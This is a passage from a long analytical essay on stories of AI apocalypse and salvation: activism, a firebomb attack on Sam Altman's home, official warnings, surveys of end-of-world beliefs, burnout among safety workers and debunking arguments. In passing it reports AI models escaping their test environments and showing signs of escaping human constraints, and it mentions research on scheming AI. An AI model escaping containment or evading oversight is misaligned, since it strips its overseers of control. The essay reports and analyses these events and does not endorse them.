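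Some people in AI safety dislike the plan. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up every concern will drop extinction, the one that nobody else will defend. Leicht also thinks that the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks that the field has to take "side roads" because the direct route has failed.

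The evidence so far is mixed. Public anger about children and chatbots has mostly produced narrow measures, such as a California law on companion chatbots and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves worry that campaigns could stall at age limits, which would do nothing about superintelligence. But the forum essay traces Britain's Online Safety Act to the death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram had shown harmful content. The Act gave Ofcom, Britain's existing communications regulator, new powers over online platforms. Ministers have kept extending the Act, and it now covers AI chatbots.

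Data centres are a special case because stopping them could slow AI, whatever the protesters' reasons. More than 800 groups in 49 American states oppose them. By the essay's figures, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. This has probably hindered AI companies more than any march about extinction, though they can often build elsewhere. Residents complain about water, noise and bills, and a developer who dealt with those complaints might win them over without making AI any safer.

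The industry has responded with political spending. Leading the Future, backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they act independently of the candidates. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. According to the forum essay, there are 3,570 registered federal lobbyists on AI.

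These sums are poor evidence that salvation stories move people. Investors who expect to lose money under regulation have a reason to give whether or not they believe AI will cure every disease. A promise of cures and abundance may still help them justify the spending to voters and to themselves. They also need far fewer supporters than the protesters, who have little money and rely on turnout, because a few large donors can pay for a campaign.

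### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Federal prosecutors say he travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to Courthouse News. He had reportedly also written posts about the existential risk from AI.

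His lawyer gives a different explanation, saying that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Both explanations could be true, since a seriously ill person can take a target from a story that millions of others have heard without harming anyone.

The federal complaint charges him with attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law (U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026)). In state court, he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday 2026). His lawyer called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused the prosecutors of exploiting his illness to win favour with a billionaire, while the district attorney called it a targeted attack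 (WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026)). No court had tested the evidence by 8 July, when a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had no role in the group but had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

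Many people outside the AI world reacted with jokes and approval online. This suggests that hostility to AI executives doesn't depend on the extinction story, and that someone who had never heard the story could attack an executive.

In 2012 James Hughes, the sociologist who classified types of millennial thinking, had forecast violence over these technologies. He thought the danger was growing because people on all sides believed humanity's future was at stake. His precedents included Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1996, and anarchists who had recently attacked nanotechnology researchers. Hughes was puzzled that so few people who feared superintelligence had done more than give a little money to research. He suggested that these men had mostly not grown up with guns, saw the computer as their tool for change, and rarely lived near anyone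 who shared their views. He expected the next attackers to come from armed, close-knit groups on the apocalyptic fringe, especially the religious right.

If the prosecutors are right, Hughes predicted the kind of target better than the kind of attacker. The suspect allegedly drew on secular writing about AI risk and appears to have acted alone. Many believers have also moved closer together since 2012, into group houses in the Bay Area, without turning to violence against AI companies. The Zizians' violence seems to have come more from their theory of how to respond to threats. One attack in fourteen years is too little evidence to confirm or refute the forecast.

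Transformer offers the climate movement as a counterexample. Activists have warned the public for decades that climate change threatens civilisation, and they have built a mass movement without the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Organising may even reduce the risk of violence by giving angry people something else to do. This is a good reason to doubt that frightening messages lead to violence in general, but the comparison has limits. Climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, while AI stories often involve a short deadline and a few named people who could cause everyone's death, which makes it easier to find an individual to blame.

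The effect on rare violence is also very hard to measure. If a warning reaches 100 million people and one of them attacks somebody, researchers cannot tell from that case whether the attacker would have found another cause without the warning. Organisations can still control what they say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

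### Inevitable yet avoidable

Governments can act on a story even when few citizens have marched for it. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, argues that people who warn of catastrophe from climate change or AI present it as inevitable if people carry on as they are but avoidable if they act now. A story of this kind turns present choices into moral ones, makes political action legitimate and gives officials a reason to spend money. Mascareño thinks it may also lead officials to oversimplify the causes, ignore other possible futures and perform rituals when they should be seeking explanations.

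Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same structure in three very different texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms to marginalised communities. Each describes a future that will arrive unless people adopt the writer's remedy, and each remedy would give authority to different people.

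| Text | What happens if nothing changes | Who should have more say | Who should have less |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence destroys humanity | Governments acting together, advised by experts | AI companies |
| Andreessen | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | Entrepreneurs and investors | Regulators |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing injustice | Communities that AI affects | Large companies and elite researchers |

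Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic, which seems too strong. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. Their analysis also rests on one text per group. It is more useful for asking who would gain power from each remedy, and two official warnings of November 2026 show why that question matters.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee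 on AI.

This fits Mascareño's description closely. The danger is near, people can still avert it, and the warning comes with a new committee and a diplomatic project. But the description would fit almost any official warning with a plan, including a well-founded one about floods. To show that the story legitimises policy, one would need to find a measure that officials could not easily have justified without it. Independent checks and disclosure of incidents can be justified on ordinary grounds, such as preventing fraud and faulty products, but insisting that humans remain in control of self-improving AI is harder to justify without appealing to the larger danger.

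The story has so far given more support to diplomacy than to legislation. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A good argument for this order is that a British law cannot restrain a laboratory in California or Beijing. Putting principles first also allows a government to look resolute about extinction without yet imposing anything on a company. If the compact cannot be enforced, Mascareño's remark about rituals will seem to apply to it.

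The other warning came from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) said that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

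In 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev described China's AI policy as a strategy for economic growth and social stability that did not adopt Western ideas of existential risk. That may have been accurate then, and growth may still come first in practice, but the essay shows that a leading party journal now also publishes a version of the extinction story.

Burnham and *Qiushi* both draw on the fear that AI will escape human control, but that fear can support an elected leader or a one-party state, depending on who invokes it and what powers they already have. In Britain, the prime minister's office gains a committee and a leading part in a G20 negotiation. In China, the party already directs the state, so a demand for human control is likely to mean more control by the party. MIRI would give authority to governments in general, but doesn't specify which governments or who within them would hold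 it.

Neither case shows how the story reached the people in charge. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas enter policy through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and recommend interviewing those involved. Possible influences on Burnham include ControlAI's lobbying, the models that escaped their test environments that summer, and voters, 89 per cent of whom want an independent AI regulator with real powers, according to the forum essay. Officials who read about the escapes might have reached the same conclusion without a movement's help. Drafts of the speech and the briefings behind it would show which of these influences his advisers were discussing when they chose to warn of a tipping point.

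## Do the stories help people cope?

Few people who hear that AI may end the world can lobby a minister or join a laboratory, but all of them have to live with the thought. It may frighten them, but believers often say that stories about the end of the world give them purpose or calm. If the stories do comfort people, that might help explain why people keep telling them.

### What people might find comforting

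A story about the end can explain why the present feels disordered. Suppose someone's employer has cut half the design team, their child confides in a chatbot, and the news is full of reports about AI models escaping from test environments. These events may be easier to bear as signs of a single process than as unrelated shocks. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has studied groups that discuss the future of AI, suggests that people can find it reassuring to feel they know where AI is heading, even when they despair at the prospect.

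The story may also help people believe that their suffering will lead to something better. People who lose their jobs to AI may accept the loss more easily if they see it as a step towards an age of abundance. The plain extinction story offers no such hope, though some writers have found a lesser comfort in stories of ruin. Palladium gives the example of Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, in which a long succession of human species rises and falls until the Sun threatens the last of them. In his introduction, Stapledon asks readers to accept that humanity may be "a minor and unsuccessful episode in a vaster drama". This view makes the loss part of something larger but does not make up for it.

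Believers may also gain a sense of purpose. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people are strongly attracted to the idea of having special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world, and that it can give them a purpose and a community. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on problems such as AI risk. Its interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, recalled feeling a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, and said therapists had described the same experience in their clients. Mike Blume gave a similar account of Benton House in Brennan's interviews.

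Salvation stories about AI also offer the hope of escaping death, for example through uploaded minds, which Geraci compared with purified bodies. Religious believers do seem to get some comfort from a similar hope. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies comparing belief in literal immortality with belief in symbolic immortality, which means living on through one's children, work or country. People who believed in literal immortality found the end of the world easier to accept. This makes sense because symbolic immortality depends on the world surviving.

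An uploaded mind is more like a country in this respect, since it needs computers, electricity and someone to maintain them. The hope of uploading may therefore make ordinary death less frightening and an AI catastrophe more so, because a person who expects to live for ever has more to lose than one who expects another forty years. There is also some evidence that people without religion turn to science when they think about death. Zarzeczna cites a 2013 study by Farias and colleagues in which non-religious people expressed a stronger belief in science after being reminded of death, though that belief may not have comforted them.

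### Rehearsing the disaster

The media scholar Richard Grusin used the term "premediation" for the way news and entertainment rehearse disasters before they happen. He argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American media began to imagine so many possible catastrophes that the next one could not be the same kind of shock. The rehearsals did not have to be accurate, and they kept people slightly anxious all the time but protected them from being overwhelmed.

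Stories about AI may work this way. When Boston Dynamics released a video in 2018 of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles, Singler found Twitter users joking about Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. They were expressing fear, but they could do it through a joke and a familiar plot.

Greenberg gives a reason to doubt that rehearsal contains anxiety for long. He describes a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. People usually become less afraid of things they face often, but this friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful. The friend learns that flying is safe for people who stay vigilant, so the fear persists. Someone who reads every new forecast of superintelligence may similarly come to feel that stopping would be dangerous.

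Grusin and Greenberg could both be right, because people can be more anxious before a disaster and still be less shocked when it happens. The escapes of AI models in summer 2026 would have been a good occasion to test whether rehearsal softens the shock. If it does, people who already knew such scenarios should have been less shaken than equally worried people who did not.

### Billet's survey of end-of-world beliefs

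In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied how people's beliefs about the end of the world relate to their responses to danger. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

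After the questionnaire, each participant read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists the paper's extreme actions as spending a tenth of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and getting rid of the whole government and social order.

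The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief. The table shows how each was related to people's responses, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Dimension | What it measures | People who scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
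| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Saw risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether divine or supernatural forces will cause it | Supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence the individual has over it | Accepted drastic government and economic measures more readily |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will ultimately be good or bad | If they thought it good, tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

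Felton reports that 28.9 per cent of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so the national figure may differ. Younger people were more likely to hold such beliefs, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

*Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a substantial link for a survey of this kind, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Political conservatism accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. StudyFinds contrasts this figure with the other two, which is misleading because those measure variation in responses to risk.

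### Why would people who welcome the end try to prevent it?

Billet and his colleagues found that people who expected the apocalypse to end well tolerated more risk and also supported more extreme action. This puzzled the researchers, because someone who welcomes the apocalypse might be expected to do nothing. The result remained when they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

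The stories may help people cope partly because a good end often means a new beginning. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes research on mostly young evangelical students, for whom the apocalypse offered a possibility of renewal instead of destruction. People who expect renewal may accept a great deal of disruption to reach it, whether from a disaster or from a government's response to one.

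The list of extreme actions suggests another explanation. Overthrowing the social order is an unusual way to prevent a catastrophe, and it might appeal to someone who wants that order to end anyway. Comparing support for the three actions would help test this. If people who expected a good end favoured revolution but not the spending, they probably wanted upheaval more than protection. If they favoured all three about equally, a general willingness to accept drastic change would be more likely.

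These findings are hard to apply to AI in particular. The paper's abstract and the university's account describe the results for the five risks together. If the groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about technological risk, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. A person might also expect God to bring about a good end and still see AI as an ordinary danger unrelated to that end.

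### Does tolerating risk mean feeling calm?

Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. "There's evidence that these beliefs help us cope with an uncertain world," he said. This fits well with two of the consolations, having a part to play and believing that suffering leads to something better.

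The survey is weak evidence that these beliefs help people cope. The researchers randomly assigned the risk each person read about, not their beliefs about the end of the world, so the survey cannot show what those beliefs cause. Calm people may find it easier to believe in a happy ending, or a supportive congregation might give its members both the belief and the calm. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, which makes temperament a less likely explanation, but they could not rule out everything else that believers share.

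People can also tolerate a risk without feeling comforted. A soldier may accept a high chance of injury and still be terrified. According to Billet, people who think the world will end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do, so whatever comfort they get does not remove the fear. To show that a belief soothes people, researchers would need to measure whether distress falls after people adopt it, or give people different versions of a story and compare how they feel some weeks later.

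Evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end more positively, while non-religious people hardly ever did. The people who tell doom stories about AI are mostly non-religious. If a good ending makes the apocalypse bearable, many of them have no such ending to look forward to, unless they also believe in the paradise that a safe superintelligence might bring.

### Existential hope and existential despair

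Singler calls the two moods of AI stories "existential hope" and "existential despair", and thinks anxiety underlies both. Her example of hope is a small transhumanist conference at a British university. One speaker argued for a strong ethical duty to abolish unpleasant experiences, and proposed using technology to make people happier from birth. The audience, mostly students, discussed leaving the Earth for the stars in bodies that might no longer be human. Singler argues that such hopes reflect distress at how people live now, and the speaker did call the need to end suffering urgent.

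Her example of despair is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member of LessWrong posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence wants to have existed sooner, because it could then have prevented more suffering. To motivate people in the past, it punishes anyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of them. Just hearing the argument would therefore put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the thought experiment, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

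The Basilisk story gives its audience special knowledge and a role, two of the things that are supposed to console people, but a threat forces the role on them. A role is probably comforting only if people can choose it and have some chance of doing it well. Some readers joked that they had heard the same story in Sunday school, and most seem to have been unharmed.

Singler observed these groups but did not measure anyone's distress, so her work shows what forms hope and fear take better than it shows how common or severe they are. Her claim about hope is also hard to test, because someone might look forward to a cure for cancer out of anxiety about a relative who has the disease, or simply because a cure would be wonderful.

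Surveys of the general public suggest that many people have no strong feelings about AI to manage. PsyPost describes a study in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad". Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about extinction can raise concern about catastrophe, but they asked people to judge risks, and people can rate a danger as serious without being distressed by it.

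### Burnout among people who work on catastrophe

People who think about these dangers all day are more likely to feel the effects. In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of those who answered, 68 per cent had trouble switching off after work, 60 per cent felt like impostors, 59 per cent had experienced some burnout, 56 per cent felt guilt and 54 per cent felt anxiety or worry. The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. More than half said such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

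Rodriguez gives the number of respondents as about 80, but Greenberg explained that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Even in a random sample of 80, a result of 68 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. People who are struggling may also be more willing to fill in a survey about psychological difficulties, but those who had already left the field because of burnout were less likely to take part.

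The survey also cannot isolate the effect of doomsday stories. Someone who campaigns against factory farming may be unable to relax because animals are suffering now, which has nothing to do with an apocalypse. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years, and people at that stage in many demanding jobs worry about whether they are good enough. A fair test would compare respondents with people of the same age in equally competitive and insecure jobs, such as junior academics, and check whether the respondents who expect extinction soonest are the most exhausted.

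The respondents' own words do suggest that the stakes play a part, though. One wrote that the world's needs never run out, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Surgeons can go home when an operation is over, but people who think they are helping to save humanity have no clear point at which to stop. The sense of purpose that first attracted them may also keep them from resting. Therapists told Rodriguez that the early high can give way to a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, and later to cycles of frantic work and collapse. They were describing people who had sought therapy, so the pattern may be less common among everyone else.

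### "Death with Dignity" and its critics

Yudkowsky offered an unusual way to cope in an April 2022 LessWrong post announcing that his institute, MIRI, had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The title was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was real. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises his argument that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan. By its account, he thinks people should still try to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to think of themselves as dying with dignity.

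The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50 to about 67 per cent also doubles them, from 1:1 to 2:1. The two improvements therefore count almost equally in log odds, although the second adds nearly seventeen times as much to the probability of survival. For researchers who think survival is very unlikely, measuring progress in log odds makes a small improvement feel like an achievement, so they can take pride in good work even if they expect to fail.

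The reply accepts the gloomy forecast and the goal for the sake of argument, and objects only to the mindset. Its writer found the idea of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing", but recognised that other people's minds work differently. At least one reader said that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears. The reply takes its alternative from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. The player should assume that the card will come and play accordingly.

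This is more hopeful, but people who think about AI this way might talk themselves into reckless or harmful acts because nothing else seems likely to work. A card player who is about to lose similarly has good reason to gamble wildly, since a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The idea of dignity at least gives people a reason to behave well when they expect to lose.

In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Public communication and policy became its top priority. Its leaders may simply have changed their minds about what could work, but the change also gave people who had nearly given up on the technical problem something to do.

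Greenberg's 2026 advice applies however likely doom is. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for their fears, but he thinks this does not help people who have already studied the evidence and still expect a catastrophe. He suggests instead that they choose a few trusted news sources, ignore the rest, and find motives for working other than guilt. He argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, and that everyone needs rest, even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning.

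Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but added that reading every update does not make anyone safer. This seems right for most people, although a researcher who monitors dangerous models for a living cannot follow the advice as easily. Greenberg based his recommendations on general research into therapy and self-improvement, and Rodriguez said that neither she nor Greenberg was an expert on the mental health of people who work on existential risk. A trial comparing Greenberg's methods with Yudkowsky's would be interesting, but it might be hard to recruit enough safety researchers.

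### Who finds comfort in the stories

The stories probably comfort people most when they allow for a good ending and give believers a task they can put down at the end of the day. A newcomer to AI safety who thinks the problem is solvable and has just made friends working on it may be happier than before. After several years of short deadlines and unlimited responsibility, the same person may be exhausted. Someone who expects extinction and sees nothing to do about it gets little from the story except an explanation.

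Such a person may also make decisions that are hard to reverse. Palladium's essay says that believers in a technological apocalypse may forgo having children or stop saving for retirement. According to Rodriguez, people who work on existential risk sometimes delay having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. These choices may be sensible if the forecast is right, but they could do people serious harm if it is wrong.

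It is less clear that comfort keeps the stories going. Palladium's essay estimates that the public gives an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive, after which most people drift away without anyone announcing that it won't happen. If they had relied on the story for comfort, one might expect them to hold on to it longer. But they may have found the same explanation and purpose in another apocalypse, for example by moving from nuclear winter to climate change. Researchers could learn more by following people who leave AI safety to see whether they feel relieved or lost and whether they soon take up another cause with a deadline.

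## Does explaining what a story does show that it is false?

Warnings of extinction could be true even if someone proved that they raise money, hold group houses together and give anxious people a purpose, though many readers would take that proof as permission to worry less. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the long history of bold predictions about AI partly to vague theories, the worldviews of the people involved and "opportunistic temptations" to exploit the turmoil around the technology. This explanation could also be correct without any of the predictions being wrong.

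### The debunking argument

Philosophers use the name "debunking argument" for an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. Applied to stories about AI, it has three steps:

1. The story meets a need of the people who tell it, such as money, company or a sense of purpose.
2. Because of that need, they would tell it whether or not it were true.
3. So the fact that they tell it is no evidence that it is true.

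Most such arguments are weak where they infer that because people need a story, they would tell it whether or not it was true. Thirsty hikers want there to be a stream ahead. If they announce one every half-hour whatever they hear, their companions should ignore them. But if they announce one only when they hear water, their companions should believe them, even though the hikers are thirsty.

A story can pass the feedback test for a social function and still be informative in this way. The test shows that a benefit makes people tell the story more often than they otherwise would, but they might tell it even more often if it were true. One way to check is to look at how tellers respond to new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both earlier and later as evidence came in, so it is harder to argue that they would say the same thing whatever happened. That argument is easier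 to make about Kurzweil, who has kept his dates for decades.

The argument concludes only that a piece of support is missing. Someone who infers that the story is false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but benzene molecules are rings. Likewise, if Moravec's hope of uploading minds did come from the Book of Revelation, we would have learned nothing about whether anyone can upload a mind. Critics who call a forecast "apocalyptic" without giving any further argument are relying on their readers to commit the fallacy.

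### How much the telling is worth

Suppose a listener initially gives a story about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true, a figure statisticians call the prior. How much the listener should change this estimate on hearing people tell the story depends on how much more likely people are to tell it if it is true than if it is false. Imagine 1,000 such stories, of which 100 are true and 900 are false.

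| How often people tell the stories | True stories told | False stories told | Chance that a told story is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 30% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones | 30 | 540 | about 5% |

A listener who thinks a story has a 10 per cent chance of being true learns nothing from hearing it if people are equally likely to tell it whether it is true or false. If they are three times as likely to tell it when it is true, the listener should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. A successful debunking argument brings the estimate back to 10 per cent, but no lower.

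To get below 10 per cent, a critic has to show that people are less likely to tell the story when it is true. One argument for this is that executives who really expected their product to kill everyone would stop making it, so an executive who warns and carries on is probably insincere. Some versions of the charge that warnings are marketing rely on this argument. But it concerns what the executive believes, and it bears on the truth of the story only if executives are good judges of the danger, which critics who make the charge tend to doubt.

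Suppose a laboratory runs a test, and the result is four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, which the result raises to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Debunking the storytellers does not change this figure, because the test result did not depend on them. A listener who had also treated the storytellers' word as evidence would have reached odds of 12 to 9, or 57 per cent, and should return to 31 per cent after the debunking.

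This calculation treats the telling of the story and the test of it as independent. If believers designed the test and chose which results to publish, the need that led them to tell the story could also have influenced the test, which should then count for less. This is why the worry about a small, overlapping group of researchers studying scheming AI matters, but it is more a reason to repeat their experiments than to ignore them.

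### The record of failed apocalypses

The 10 per cent is an invented figure, and the debunking argument gives no basis for choosing a better one. Geraci has tried to get one from history. In an essay written around 2018 for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, he says that the links between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies". Taken alone, this is close to the genetic fallacy, but he adds the better reason that "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true".

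A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows roughly how much evidence such a record might provide. After n attempts with s successes, it estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (s + 1) / (n + 2). If 200 predictions of apocalypse have all failed, then by this rule the next has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about half a per cent.

The answer depends on which cases one counts. Forecasts that a machine would beat the world chess champion or hold a conversation have a much better record than religious prophecies, though many of them came true late. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Geoffrey Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that nature offers few cases of a less clever system controlling a cleverer one. By that record, people would normally lose control of a machine cleverer than they are. Laplace's rule assumes that the next case is like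 the earlier ones, but people mostly disagree about whether superintelligence is more like the Second Coming, a chess computer or a rival species.

The old predictions are not simple to score either. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would end European civilisation. It did not, but he was right to fear what bombers would do to Europe's cities.

Geraci concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil could point to real technical achievements, and that charting them is "at least more promising" than reporting a vision one had in the night. He objects that such charts leave out surprises and economic limits, and that exponential growth cannot continue for ever. Both objections are correct, but a trend can last long enough to pass human ability even if it eventually ends. Geraci was also judging at a time when Moravec's future looked little closer to him than it had in the 1980s, and Kurzweil's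 team at Google was working on suggested replies to emails. The gap between such work and godlike machines seemed to him larger than advocates admitted. The remaining gap is much smaller now, although nobody has uploaded a mind.

Predictions of extinction raise a further problem because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets each face a danger with an even chance of killing everyone there. Historians on the roughly 500 planets with survivors would all report that every extinction warning so far had been a false alarm. They would report the same if the danger had killed everyone on only one of the 1,000 planets.

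Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner before a firing squad whose shots all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconcile the two cases. Survivors can also learn about the danger by counting near misses and smaller disasters. The reply does not apply to stories of salvation, which were Geraci's main target, because anyone can notice that a promised resurrection has not happened.

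### Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review of 81 papers

One can also examine the arguments themselves, leaving aside the storytellers and their predecessors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did this in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications, and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81. At least two of the three read each paper, looking for assumptions that the writers relied on but did not defend.

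They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, as a rival that wins at games or passes exams. Many refer to consciousness, self-awareness or autonomy, often as something machines will eventually achieve. Probability estimates are very common. One writer gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within a few years, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn their authors into experts on the future. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. An exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will constrain AI's growth.

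The review concludes that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. The phrase comes from the historian David Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present.

The findings are a good reason to discount many of the papers. A writer who assumes that machines will become conscious has given readers no reason to expect it. But finding 81 weak arguments for a claim, like debunking 81 storytellers, returns readers to their starting view without showing that the claim is "implausible". Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and they never say how likely a catastrophe would have to be to count as plausible.

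Two of their complaints also matter less than they suggest. A machine would not need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal. The neglected background conditions could raise or lower the risk. A shortage of chips would slow AI development, but rivalry between countries might lead developers to skip safety tests.

The choice of papers also limits the review. Bareis and colleagues left out blogs and books, although they note that much of the debate takes place there, and they acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish outside the two databases. They also ran their search before most of the evidence that people now argue about appeared. Their account of who promotes the idea of existential risk is odd in places. They credit Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to move it into the centre of American policy, although Thiel links such warnings to the Antichrist and Andreessen's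 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes.

### Reassuring stories have their uses too

Bareis and colleagues give readers a checklist, which includes asking whether writers have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This question is sensible, and it applies equally to people who play the danger down. It even applies to the review, which complains that social scientists and humanities scholars have too small a part in the debate. Its authors would benefit if officials agreed, but they may still be right.

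Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" because it depends on dubious assumptions and a machine would first have to overcome many physical limits. It adds that researchers will have several natural opportunities to step in. In a related story, AI is an ordinary technology that will spread gradually, like electricity, and change how people work without ending or saving the world.

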